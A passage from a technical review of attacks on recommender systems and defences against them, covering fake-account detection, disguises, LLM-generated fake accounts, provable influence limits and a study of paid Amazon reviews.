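| MeanVar | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| FMTD | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
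| TMF | 0.194 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.267 |

FMTD separated the segment and love/hate accounts from real users almost perfectly. Profile length did best against the random and average attacks, but the averaged results overstate how well it works because they include many profiles far longer than an attacker needs. MeanVar, which the group designed for the average attack, was one of the least useful features against that attack when used alone.

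A feature that is weak alone can still help when combined with others. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2006) found in *Classification features for attack detection in collaborative recommender systems* that a classifier using features derived from attack models outperformed earlier, more general detection algorithms.

### What the classifier caught

Williams split the smaller MovieLens dataset in half. He added 19 simulated attacks of various types and profile lengths to one half and trained a classifier with 15 features on it. He then tested the classifier on new attacks in the other half. For the segment attack, he trained it on attacks aimed at fans of Harrison Ford films and tested it on attacks aimed at fans of horror films. He assumed that all the original MovieLens accounts were genuine.

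Random and bandwagon push attacks were easy to detect even when each fake account had rated only 3% of the films. Average and segment attacks were harder to detect with profiles that short but became easier as profiles grew longer. Short profiles lowered the detection rate more in nuke attacks than in push attacks, and they also made the love/hate attack hard to detect. Across all these tests, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1% to 3% of real users.

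Detection of random, average and bandwagon push attacks slowly got worse as the number of fake accounts grew, probably because so many fake profiles made their own patterns look normal. Detection of segment and love/hate attacks got much better, because those accounts are nearly identical and each additional one makes the common target more obvious. When segment accounts equalled only 0.5% of the users, the classifier missed most of them.

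That weakness matters because a small segment attack is one of the easiest ways to reach likely buyers. Even when the system ignored flagged accounts, very small segment attacks shifted predictions for their intended audience, and the older detector from Chirita and colleagues limited the damage better than the DePaul classifier did. Once fake accounts reached 3% of the users, the DePaul classifier almost neutralised segment attacks, except very large ones. It also did better than the older detector against all average and random attacks except the largest ones.

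Yang reviewed detectors published up to 2015 and found that many still did poorly when profiles contained few ratings or there were few fake accounts. He added features that measure which items an account rates, such as the share of its ratings that went to popular items.

### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if fake accounts are rare. Suppose 1% of a site's 10,000 accounts are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the honest users. It would flag 95 fake accounts and 495 honest ones.

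| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged accounts, or 16%, are fake. For half of the flagged accounts to be fake, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of the honest users.

Williams's classifier had fewer false alarms, but it would face the same problem. With 943 real users, a 1% attack consists of nine fake accounts. If the classifier caught all nine but also flagged 3% of the real users, it would flag about 28 real people, three times the number of fakes.

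Whether this is acceptable depends on what the operator does with flagged accounts. Williams left them out of the predictions. When there was no attack, this excluded about 3% of real users and increased the average prediction error from 0.7742 to 0.7772 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Closing the accounts or deleting their reviews would harm these users much more.

### Monitoring items over time

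The DePaul group also looked for suspicious items. One method was based on control charts, which factory engineers use to check whether a machine's output has drifted outside its normal range. Williams grouped films with similar numbers of ratings and similar averages, then calculated the range in which a film's average should fall. He treated any film outside that range as a possible target.

In push attacks with fake accounts equal to 3% of the users, the control chart identified every target among films with few ratings and among poorly rated films with a moderate number of ratings. It did worse on popular, highly rated films, whose averages have little room to rise. Those films are also the hardest to push, so missing them does less harm. The chart detected nuke attacks of the same size at a high rate in every group of films.

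A second method compares an item with its own past. It raises an alarm when

$$|\bar{x}_{t}-\mu| > z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where x̄ₜ is the item's average rating in the latest time window, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its earlier ratings, n is the number of those earlier ratings, and z is 1.96 in Williams's tests. He divided seven months of ratings into three-day windows, treated the first two months as trustworthy, and spread each attack over the next 60 days. The method could show which film was under attack, in which direction and when, but it raised many more false alarms than the control chart.

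The formula helps explain those false alarms. If a film has 100 earlier ratings with a standard deviation of 1 point, the method allows the new average to differ from the earlier one by only about 0.2 points. But the average of four honest ratings in a three-day window typically differs from the film's true average by about 0.5 points. A threshold based on the number of ratings in the new window would raise fewer alarms.

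In *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, Shams and Leith (2023) criticise time-based methods on other grounds. These methods assume that fake ratings arrive within a short period, and their results depend on the length of the time window. The designers of one later method tested it only on items with at least 500 ratings, which excludes new products.

Even so, monitoring items can greatly reduce the base-rate problem. Suppose an alarm picks out a film rated by ten honest users and ten fake accounts. Half of the suspects are fake, instead of 1%. The detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms would on average flag 9.5 fake accounts and 0.5 honest ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. Williams likewise recommended using item alarms to decide which accounts to examine.

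### Detection by principal components

Bhaskar Mehta and Wolfgang Nejdl developed a method that, unlike a classifier, needs no examples of the attacks it is supposed to find. It uses principal component analysis, which summarises a large table of numbers by finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in it.

The method, as Shams and Leith explain it, treats every user as a variable and every item as an observation, and calculates how strongly each user's ratings follow the main patterns in the data. Real users tend to rate many of the same popular films, and their likes and dislikes on those films produce the patterns. Fake accounts that rate randomly chosen filler items have fewer films in common with other users, so they follow the patterns only weakly. On a graph of users by the two strongest patterns, the fakes cluster near the origin. The operator then flags a fixed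 share of users, starting with those closest to the origin.

When Shams and Leith tested the method, they flagged the closest 10% of users, while the fake accounts equalled 5%. So fewer than half of the flagged accounts could be fake, even if the method caught every fake account. It caught nearly all of them when the attacker chose filler items from a wide range of films.

The method failed when the attacker rated only popular films, a disguise that Zunping Cheng and Neil Hurley had suggested in 2009. The table gives the share of average attacks that the method detected as the attacker narrowed the filler items to the most popular ones.

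| Dataset | Top 60% | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | 100% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 96% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Netflix | 100% | 98% | 25% | 0% |

### What a disguise costs the attacker

If the DePaul group's argument is right, a disguise like this should weaken the attack. Williams tested three other disguises. Noise injection adds a small random amount to each filler rating. User shifting raises or lowers all of an account's filler ratings by the same amount, which varies from account to account. Target shifting gives the target a 4 instead of a 5 in a push attack, or a 2 instead of a 1 in a nuke attack.

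When profiles were short, the first two disguises cut the detection rate by more than 37% for the average push attack and by more than 50% for the random nuke attack. On a system without detection, the disguised push attacks were nearly as effective as the originals.

User shifting does little to weaken an attack because the system subtracts each account's own average before it calculates a correlation. Adding half a point to every filler rating therefore leaves the account's similarity to its victims unchanged, unless some ratings hit the end of the scale. MeanVar compares the ratings directly with the items' averages, without this correction, so a profile that matched them suspiciously well before the shift no longer does.

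Target shifting fits the DePaul argument better. When an account's ratings centre on 3.6, giving the target item a 4 instead of a 5 cuts the boost in the prediction formula from 1.4 points to 0.4. Williams confirmed that target shifting weakened the attack, and it did little to hide average or random attacks from his classifier. It worked better against another detector that Shams and Leith tested, which flags ratings far from what the system would have predicted. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, target shifting cut that detector's detection rate from 100% to 51% for average attacks and from 100% to 19% for random attacks.

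Rating only popular films does not seem to weaken the attack. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, compared this version of the average attack with the ordinary one, using three sets of Amazon ratings and two recommender systems. The disguised version got the target into more top-ten lists in all six comparisons and shifted predictions further in five. Its filler items came from the most popular 10%. In Shams and Leith's tests, principal component analysis had caught no fake raters at that setting.

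So the DePaul argument is too optimistic about individual accounts. The attacks that researchers had studied were effective, but many profiles that look different are about as effective. An operator can still make some disguises less effective by changing the recommendation algorithm. Williams reduced the weight of any neighbour who shared fewer than 50 films with the customer. Together with the classifier, this limited the largest shift from any attack in that test, disguised or not, to 0.06 points, compared with 0.86 without the change. He warned that it might work less well against attacks that use popular items, because those accounts share more films with real customers.

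Shams and Leith measured how far each new batch of ratings moved the numbers that matrix factorisation had learned for an item, and rejected batches that moved them too far. They were trying to avoid relying on the look of a profile or the size of a rating. When attackers used both target shifting and popular filler items, the method detected 86% of average attacks and 65% of random ones on the smaller MovieLens dataset. Catching nearly all the disguised attacks meant rejecting about 35% of honest batches. The method also needs 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each group of users to start, so it can't protect a product that has just gone on sale.

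### Fake accounts run by language models

All these disguises follow simple rules, which a detector might eventually learn. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead let a language model run each fake account. They called the attack Agent4SR and published it in 2026 under the name AgentSA.

The language model, GPT-4o-mini, starts with the product to be pushed and invents a person who would like it, with an age, a job, interests and reviewing habits. The attacker prompts the model again to judge whether this person would want the product, and discards the persona if the answer is no. The model then selects a varied set of personas. For each fake account, it receives batches of items, picks some that suit the persona, and rates and reviews them. To keep an account's behaviour consistent, the model looks up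 that account's three most recent and three most relevant earlier ratings or reviews.

Rewritten reviews of other products also help the target. If the target is a large display screen, for example, the model may rewrite a review of a game controller to mention "peripheral devices" and an immersive experience. A recommender system that reads reviews may then link the two products and suggest the screen to people who like the controller.

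Gu and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon data for books, car products and pet supplies, with fake accounts equal to 5% of the real users. The table compares its results for books with the best result that any simpler attack achieved on the same measure. The last two systems use review text as well as ratings, and some of the simpler attacks on them included generated reviews.

| Recommender system | Prediction shift: AgentSA | Prediction shift: best simpler attack | Top-ten lists with target: AgentSA | Top-ten lists with target: best simpler attack |
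|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.74 | 0.65 | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Neural matrix factorisation | 0.91 | 0.88 | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Ratings and reviews, combined early | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Ratings and reviews, combined late | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

AgentSA was usually the strongest attack, but often by a small margin. On pet supplies, a simple segment attack against matrix factorisation beat it, getting the target into 11.6% of top-ten lists, compared with 9.3% for AgentSA. Both the personas and the reviews contributed to AgentSA's success. On the first of the two systems that read reviews, the target appeared in 1.12% of top-ten lists. This dropped to 0.78% with random personas and to 0.72% with random numbers in place of the reviews.

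AgentSA's larger advantage was in avoiding detection. Gu and colleagues ran two detectors, one that learns from labelled examples and one that doesn't. Both did worse on AgentSA's accounts than on those from any of six simpler attacks, although the researchers show these results only in a graph. The detectors examined ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shop could recognise the generated reviews from their wording.

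The researchers also did not report a test of item monitoring, which might have caught the attack. The book data has 3,441 users, so a 5% attack uses about 172 fake accounts, all rating the same target. The average book has about 12 ratings, so a typical target would jump to more than 180, nearly all of them 5s, however believable each reviewer looked. The attacker could use fewer accounts or spread them over many months, but Gu and colleagues found that smaller attacks had less effect, and a seller launching a new product may not want to wait.

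## The influence limiter and other proven limits on manipulation

Detectors look for fake accounts, but attackers have usually found a way to disguise them. Other researchers instead limit how much harm any account can do, whether or not it is fake. They have proved that these limits hold for every attack that meets certain conditions, including attacks nobody has tried yet. However, the conditions are demanding, and most of the guarantees cover recommendations as a whole, while a seller may care about only one product.

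### How the influence limiter works

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami of the University of Michigan proposed the influence limiter in 2007. Their 2008 summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, compares it to a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and profit if they move the price towards the truth. Under the influence limiter, an account gains influence over a customer's recommendations when it moves predictions closer to the ratings the customer later gives, and loses influence when it moves them further away.

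The system keeps a separate set of reputations for each customer, or for each group of customers who get the same recommendations. Suppose it has to predict the chance that Ana will like an item.

1. The operator decides how many fake accounts the system should withstand, n, and how much total damage is acceptable, c. Every account starts with a reputation of c/n.
2. Accounts rate the item one after another. After account j's rating, the underlying recommender system would change the prediction to qⱼ. The limiter moves the prediction only part of the way:

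$$p_j = p_{j-1} + \beta_j\,(q_j - p_{j-1}), \qquad \beta_j = \min(1, R_j)$$

3. Ana tries the item and rates it. If she likes it, y is 1, and otherwise y is 0. The system then updates the account's reputation, Rⱼ:

$$R_j \leftarrow R_j + \beta_j\left[(y-p_{j-1})^2 - (y-q_j)^2\right]$$

The first squared term is the prediction's error before the account rated the item. The second is the error the prediction would have had if the rating had counted in full. An account has full influence when its reputation reaches 1.

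Suppose the prediction for Ana is 0.50, and 100 fake accounts, one after another, submit a prediction of 1, meaning she will certainly like the item. If each account has a reputation of 0.01, it moves the prediction 1% of the remaining distance to 1, and the final prediction is 1 − 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. If each has a reputation of 0.0001, the final prediction is only about 0.505.

Ana then tries the item and dislikes it. In the first case, the fake accounts' combined reputation falls from 1 to about 0.47, even though no one has identified them as fake. If they then promote a second bad item that also starts at 0.50, they can raise its prediction only to about 0.69.

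### Why the total damage has a limit

Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n fake accounts can't increase its prediction errors by more than c in total. The proof for the influence limiter depends on two properties of the update rule.

The first is that a reputation can never become negative. The difference between the two squared errors is never below −1, so an account can lose at most βⱼ, which is never more than its current reputation.

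The second is that an account's reputation never rises by more than the account has reduced the error. This follows from the bowl shape of the squared-error curve. Moving a prediction 1% of the way towards a wrong answer adds at most 1% of the error that the full move would add, while moving it 1% of the way towards the right answer removes at least 1% of what the full move would remove.

An account whose reputation starts at c/n and can't fall below zero can therefore do at most c/n more harm than good over its lifetime. Together, n such accounts can do at most c more harm than good. In the example, the 100 accounts with reputations of 0.01 have a combined limit of 1. Their first attack raised the squared error by about 0.42 and their second by about 0.23, so they can do only about 0.35 more net harm.

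The proof makes no assumption about how many raters are honest. It also covers real people who sell their ratings, as users of the news site Digg did in 2007 through a side market for high ratings on articles. Resnick and Sami add that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly, so the limits don't give anyone a new reason to lie.

The limit applies only to net damage, so an account can earn influence by giving Ana useful ratings of cheap items and then use it to promote one expensive product. Her predictions may be no worse on balance, but the seller still profits. A seller could also buy an account from someone who had rated honestly for years.

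### The need for later feedback

The limiter can't update any reputation until Ana gives her rating. If she sees predictions for fifty items before she rates the first, an account with a reputation of 0.01 can risk the same 0.01 on all fifty. To prevent this, the operator would have to set aside the reputation already at stake, which would also slow down honest raters.

If fake accounts in a nuke attack lower the prediction for a good product, Ana may never buy it, and so never give the rating that would expose them. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias as a question for future work. For a shopping assistant, the equivalent feedback might be whether the shopper keeps or returns a product.

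The theorem also counts only the immediate change that a rating causes, so it doesn't cover attacks that work through later effects. In a system that compares users, a fake rating of one item can change which accounts count as Ana's neighbours and so distort later predictions of other items. Resnick and Sami consider such attacks a more serious threat in recommender systems than in markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily work out the later effects.

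### The cost to honest newcomers

An honest newcomer also starts with almost no influence, so the system discards most of what that person knows. Suppose a newcomer is always the first to rate items whose predictions stand at 0.50, and that at full influence each rating would move the prediction to the correct answer. Each rating then increases the newcomer's reputation by 25%, so the newcomer gains full influence after 21 items when starting from 0.01 and after 42 when starting from 0.0001. Lowering the starting reputation by a factor of 100 therefore lets the system withstand 100 times as many fake accounts, but only doubles the number of items an honest newcomer must rate to gain full influence.

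Resnick and Sami proved that the information the influence limiter loses from each honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c. In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), they then proved that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that also grows with log(n/c).

Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. A few will look well informed by luck. If 1,000 accounts guess whether Ana will like each item by tossing a coin, about one will be right ten times in a row. Among a million accounts, about one will be right twenty times in a row. A system that has to withstand that many guessers can't trust a perfect record until it is longer than luck would explain, so an honest expert has to wait just as long to be trusted. No useful recommender system can therefore withstand an unlimited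 number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore honest raters completely.

The burden on newcomers grows only logarithmically, but it could still be prohibitive in a shop. The newcomer in the example must rate 21 items that Ana later rates too, and then start again with the next customer. Few pairs of shoppers review that many of the same products. Pooling evidence from many customers would help, but Resnick and Sami left open how to do this safely.

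### Bounds that depend on the customer's own ratings

Another approach uses the customer's ratings to decide which of the other profiles to rely on. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, a paper that first appeared in 2009, compare the prediction a system makes from honest profiles alone with the one it makes after manipulators have added theirs. Each prediction is a set of probabilities, such as an 80% chance that Ana will like a product and a 20% chance that she won't. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

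$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_u p(u)\,\ln\frac{p(u)}{q(u)}$$

Here p(u) is the probability of rating u without manipulation, and q(u) is its probability with manipulation. The divergence is zero if the two predictions agree and grows as manipulation makes likely ratings look unlikely. Yan and Van Roy define distortion as the average divergence over the first n products the customer rates.

Their main theorem concerns methods that they call linear. Such a method learns how common each combination of tastes is. If it receives two sets of profiles, its result is the average of what it would have learned from each set alone, weighted by the number of profiles. When manipulators supply a share r of the profiles, the theorem states that

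$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Suppose 10% of the profiles are fake. Honest profiles still make up 90% of the mixture, whatever the fake ones contain. The system therefore gives any sequence of ratings from Ana at least 90% of the probability it would have given without the fakes. This limits the total divergence over all predictions of her ratings to ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, whether she rates ten products or a thousand. In practice, each rating she gives helps the system tell which profiles resemble her, so misleading profiles lose weight.

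The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate their ratings and know the algorithm and every honest profile. But it assumes that Ana's tastes follow the pattern the system would have learned from honest users, so it doesn't protect a customer whose tastes fit that pattern poorly.

### What the bound means for one product

Yan and Van Roy also convert the result into a limit on the root-mean-square change in predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

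$$\text{RMS distortion} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

With 10% fake profiles, the limit drops to about 0.05 after 21 ratings. With 50% fake profiles, it takes about 139.

Yan and Van Roy conclude that a system that predicts likes and dislikes with 80% accuracy could still achieve 75% under manipulation if it required 21 ratings from each new user. This appears to understate the possible loss of accuracy by a factor of two. Suppose Ana has a 75% chance of liking a product and manipulation lowers the prediction to 49%. The prediction has moved by only 26 percentage points, but the system now guesses that she will dislike the product, so its chance of being right has dropped by 50 points, from 75% to 25%. Allowing for this, 21 ratings guarantee an accuracy of only about 70%, and a guarantee of 75% takes about 85 ratings.

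The theorem also limits only the average distortion, so the ratings of a single product could change by more. It would allow a manipulator to use the whole 0.105 on one prediction, for an RMS change of about 0.23. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they can't guarantee any individual product's ratings. They chose an average because an operator doesn't know who the manipulators are or what they want. New products are especially vulnerable because fake accounts can supply nearly all their ratings while r stays tiny.

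### Why nearest neighbours can stay wrong

Yan and Van Roy built an example to show that the same bound doesn't hold for nearest-neighbour methods, which had already done badly in simulated attacks. In the example, all honest users like the odd-numbered products and dislike the even-numbered ones. They rate products in pairs and leave some pairs blank. Manipulators copy each honest profile once and fill in the blank pairs with the opposite preferences, so half of all profiles are fake.

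The system now has to predict Ana's rating of the next odd-numbered product. Her closest neighbours form three groups of equal size:

- honest users who rated the product correctly
- fake copies of those users, which give the same correct rating
- fake copies of users who left the product blank, which give the wrong rating

The system predicts 2/3 when the right answer is 1. As Ana rates more products, the honest and fake neighbours become fewer at the same rate, so the RMS distortion stays at 1/(3√2), or about 0.24. For a linear method with the same share of fake profiles, the bound drops below 0.06 after 100 ratings.

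Yan and Van Roy then tested three methods on 200,000 Netflix ratings of 500 films. They treated 4,000 users as honest and used another 1,000 to test the predictions. The fake profiles, which made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total, gave half the films top marks and imitated ordinary ratings for the rest.

The linear method in the test was kernel density estimation, which treats each profile as a rough description of a type of customer and gives more weight to the types that fit Ana's ratings. The second, naive Bayes, sorts customers into groups with different tastes. It's asymptotically linear, meaning it behaves more like a linear method as the data grows. The third used ten nearest neighbours.

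For customers with many ratings, both kernel density estimation and naive Bayes had much less distortion than the nearest-neighbour method, and both stayed below the theoretical limit throughout. When there was no attack, naive Bayes was also the most accurate of the three for customers who had rated many films. Robustness didn't require a loss of accuracy here, although none of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system.

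The theorem for asymptotically linear methods is weaker, because it shows only that distortion is very likely to stay close to the same limit if there is enough data. It also requires honest and fake profiles to be independent random draws from two fixed patterns, so it doesn't cover manipulators who adapt to the honest ratings they see. The experiment may also overstate how well the robust methods work, because a real seller would rarely promote 250 films at once.

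### Guaranteeing part of a top-ten list

A limit on average prediction error doesn't show how many items on a recommendation list will survive an attack. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that guarantees a minimum number. A system is (e, r)-provably robust for a customer if at least r items from a chosen set stay in that customer's list, whatever ratings up to e fake accounts submit. The set may be the original recommendations or the items the customer actually likes.

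PORE draws many random subsets of users and builds a separate recommender system from each one. By default, each system votes for one item for each user in its subset, and the ten items with the most votes become that user's recommendations. If only a few accounts are fake, many subsets will contain none of them, so the fake accounts can't change those systems' votes.

On the smaller MovieLens dataset, each subset contains 200 of the 943 users. With one fake account, about 79% of possible subsets are clean. This drops to about 49% with three fake accounts and about 9% with ten. If each subset had only 50 users, about 58% would be clean with ten fake accounts, but each system would have less data to learn from.

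To calculate the guarantee, Jia and colleagues assume that every contaminated subset votes for whatever the attacker wants. Let σ be the number of contaminated subsets that include the customer, divided by the number of all subsets that existed before the attack. With one vote per subset, at least r of the chosen items stay in a list of N if

$$p_{(r)} > \min_{1 \le c \le N-r+1}\ \frac{P_c + \sigma}{c}$$

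Here p₍ᵣ₎ is the vote share of the r-th ranked chosen item. To leave fewer than r chosen items in the list, the attacker has to lift at least N − r + 1 rival items to that level. P꜀ is the combined share of the c weakest of these rivals before the attack. The attacker has to divide the fake votes among these c rivals, so at least one of them ends up with no more than (P꜀ + σ)/c.

With three fake accounts and subsets of 200 users, σ is about 0.22. Suppose the ten strongest rivals have 5% of the votes between them. To remove all the chosen items from the list, the attacker must raise all ten rivals, and at least one of them can't get more than (0.05 + 0.22)/10, or 2.7%. A chosen item with more than 2.7% of the votes is therefore safe.

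Building a system for every possible subset is impossible, so Jia and colleagues built 100,000 and estimated the vote shares from those. The estimates allow for a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is wrong for at least one user. The voting did little harm to the recommendations when there was no attack. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, 33.3% of the voting system's top ten recommendations were films that users had rated in the held-out data, compared with 33.1% for an ordinary item-item system.

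### How quickly the guarantee shrinks

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to PORE that randomly removes individual ratings as well as whole users before each vote. It assumes that each fake account rates at most ten items, whereas PORE allows it to rate everything on the site. The table shows how many of ten recommendations, on average, match films in the held-out data. The first row gives the results without an attack, and the others give the guaranteed minimum under attack.

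| Fake accounts | PORE | Lai and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

With ten fake accounts, about 1% of the users, both methods guarantee almost nothing. These guarantees are for the worst case, and real attacks might do much less damage to the recommendations.

The limit of ten ratings also excludes some of the strongest attacks, such as Williams's average attack with about 50 ratings per account. Someone who knew about the limit could submit longer profiles, unless the site prevented it.

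PORE doesn't need later feedback from customers, but calculating its guarantee requires a set of ratings that contains no fake accounts. A shop that already has fake reviewers can't easily obtain such a set. Jia and colleagues designed PORE to protect the overall quality of the list. Even if nine of the ten original items are guaranteed to stay, the attacker's product can take the tenth place, which may be all the seller wanted. Jia and colleagues did not set a limit on how many customers would see a promoted product, leaving that for future work.

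### Limiting what a seller's own text can change

All these methods limit the influence of accounts or profiles, but a seller can also rewrite a product's title or description. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on short-video platforms, which have to rank new videos before anyone has watched them. In its simulations, a creator could change a video's cover, title and hashtags but not the video itself. In one test, these changes raised new videos by an average of 32 percentile points in the rankings for viewers with unrelated interests. Random words raised them by 25.7 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on matching the text to the audience.

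Training the system to resist such edits only cut the gain from about 29 points to 16 and made its recommendations roughly 13% less accurate. It also penalised honest creators, whose videos lost almost seven points when they merely repeated their own title on the cover.

Wang and colleagues therefore scored new videos mainly on their frames, with any text masked out. The cover and title can change the score by no more than a fixed amount, γ. This reduced the attacker's gain by 81% and raised the share of relevant new videos that reached a user's top 100 from 11.3% to 17.0%.

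The guarantee doesn't require later ratings or a limit on the number of fake accounts, because a new video has no ratings to falsify. It assumes, however, that the creator can't easily change the video itself. An online shop has no equally reliable material for judging a new product, since the seller writes the description and may have paid for the reviews.

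## Fake reviews on Amazon: what sellers do in practice

Many Amazon sellers pay real customers to post five-star reviews, whereas the attacker in the simulations opens dozens of accounts and decides what each one rates. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracks the ratings and sales of about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited paid reviewers on Facebook.

### How a seller buys a review

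Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 Facebook groups a day in which sellers were looking for reviewers. The average group had about 16,000 members and received 568 requests a day, though some people belonged to several groups and were counted in each. Facebook sometimes deleted the groups, but new ones soon appeared.

A seller posts a photo of the product and some search terms. An interested member replies by private message, finds the product by searching Amazon, and buys it. The seller doesn't send a link, because Amazon might use it to detect the arrangement. Sellers typically ask the reviewer to wait ten days before posting and encourage a long review with photos. Once the five-star review appears, the seller refunds the purchase through PayPal. Sellers of about 15% of the products also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24.

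The reviewer has bought the product, so Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase" even if they never opened the box. Sellers recruit only people with American accounts and past reviews. These reviewers already have a genuine history, so they don't need the filler items that the simulated attackers had to add to make an account look real.

Paid reviews also differ from the simulated attacks because they change the average rating and number of reviews that every shopper sees, rather than personal predictions. They may also move the product up the search results. The study by He et al. shows what sellers are willing to pay for, but it didn't measure Amazon's personalised recommendations, so it doesn't show how well collaborative filtering resists fake reviews.

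### When a fake review pays for itself

Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the reviewer's $25, about $1.64 in sales tax and a PayPal fee of about $0.73, or $27.37 in total. Amazon keeps an 8% commission and passes the other $23 to the seller. Including the $15 to make the product, the review costs the seller a net $19.37. Each sale to an ordinary customer earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it leads to about 2.4 extra sales.

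He and colleagues express this break-even number as

$$Q = \frac{1-\lambda+\tau+F+c}{\lambda-c}$$

Here λ is the seller's margin as a share of the price, τ is the sales tax rate, F is the PayPal fee and c is Amazon's commission. The price cancels out. If the same $25 product cost $20 to make, the seller would need about eight extra sales. With a margin of about 63%, one extra sale would be enough.

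Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for products that are cheap to make relative to their price, and these are often of low quality. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment and doesn't estimate how many sales a review brings in.

### Sales and ratings during a campaign

Research assistants visited the groups every week from October 2019 to June 2020 and picked products regardless of type. The researchers treated a seller's first and last recruiting posts for a product as the start and end of its campaign. The average campaign lasted 23 days, but half lasted six days or less. The researchers collected new reviews daily and sales rank twice a week. Sales rank is a product's position on Amazon's best-seller list, so a lower number means more sales.

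Sellers tended to start recruiting reviewers after several weeks of falling sales. Once they did, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The products also moved up the search results, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week.

These figures alone don't show that the reviews attracted customers. The products had been getting roughly six reviews a week, so a near-doubling means about five more, at least as many as the extra units sold. The paid reviewers' own purchases could account for much of the increase in sales. Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

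To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around that time and gained few or no extra reviews. They compared these products with 1,307 others whose campaigns had started earlier or later. After recruiting began, the sales rank number, which is lower for products that sell better, rose by about 22% for the 74 products and fell by about 16% for the others.

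The coefficient for this difference, −0.375 on a logarithmic scale, means that successful campaigns lowered the sales rank number by about 31% relative to unsuccessful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 45%. The working paper gives 45.5%, apparently from treating the decrease as an increase when converting the coefficient. Reviewers bought the products in both groups, so their purchases should largely cancel out.

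The comparison depends on a small control group of older products with more reviews, although the researchers used matching to make the groups more alike. The purge also coincided with the start of the pandemic, but the difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, so a general disruption of sales is a less likely explanation.

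### What happened afterwards

Ratings and sales began to fall within about two weeks after the last recruiting post, and average ratings ended up lower than when recruiting began. But the products kept their better search positions for at least two months, so a short campaign could keep bringing in shoppers after the seller stopped paying for it.

The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% after recruiting ended. Some of this increase is automatic because the paid five-star reviews stop, but that wouldn't explain why ratings fell below their earlier level. The researchers conclude that many buyers got a worse product than they had expected. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after the campaign.

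Among products with fake reviews, those less than four months old with eight or fewer reviews had a larger increase in sales than established ones. This fits the MovieLens finding that items with few ratings are the easiest to push. But the newer products' ratings also fell further after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, which is evidence against the view that good new products use fake reviews to win their first customers and then earn honest praise.

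### Which products bought reviews

New products have the most to gain, but only 94 of the roughly 1,500 products in the sample had started recruiting fake reviewers in their first month on Amazon. The table compares the sampled products with others that appeared in the same search results.

| | Products that bought reviews | Competing products |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 156 days | 466 days |
| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
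| Average rating | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Median price | $24 | $21 |
| Average price | $33 | $45 |

The products already had good ratings when the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers for them, perhaps because of earlier, unobserved campaigns. They came from many categories, including beauty products, kitchen goods and tools. Nearly all the sellers were independent merchants using Amazon's marketplace, and almost none were well-known brands. An assistant that distrusted only new or poorly rated products would miss most of these products.

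### Amazon's late deletions

Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook, compared with 23% for products for which the researchers hadn't seen any recruiting. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, longer text and more photos than those that stayed up. This suggests that Amazon could recognise many paid reviews even when they looked detailed and genuine. The "Verified Purchase" label didn't help to tell them apart, because 98% of the deleted reviews had it, as did 96% of the others.

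The deletions came too late to prevent most of the gain. The median deleted review stayed online for 53 days, and the average was more than 100 days, while the median campaign lasted six days. He and colleagues also saw no sign that Amazon moved these products down its search results. Because of the delay, a shopping assistant can read reviews that Amazon will later remove, and an assistant that relies on a stored copy of the page may keep using them after they are removed.

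### Finding buyers through shared reviewers

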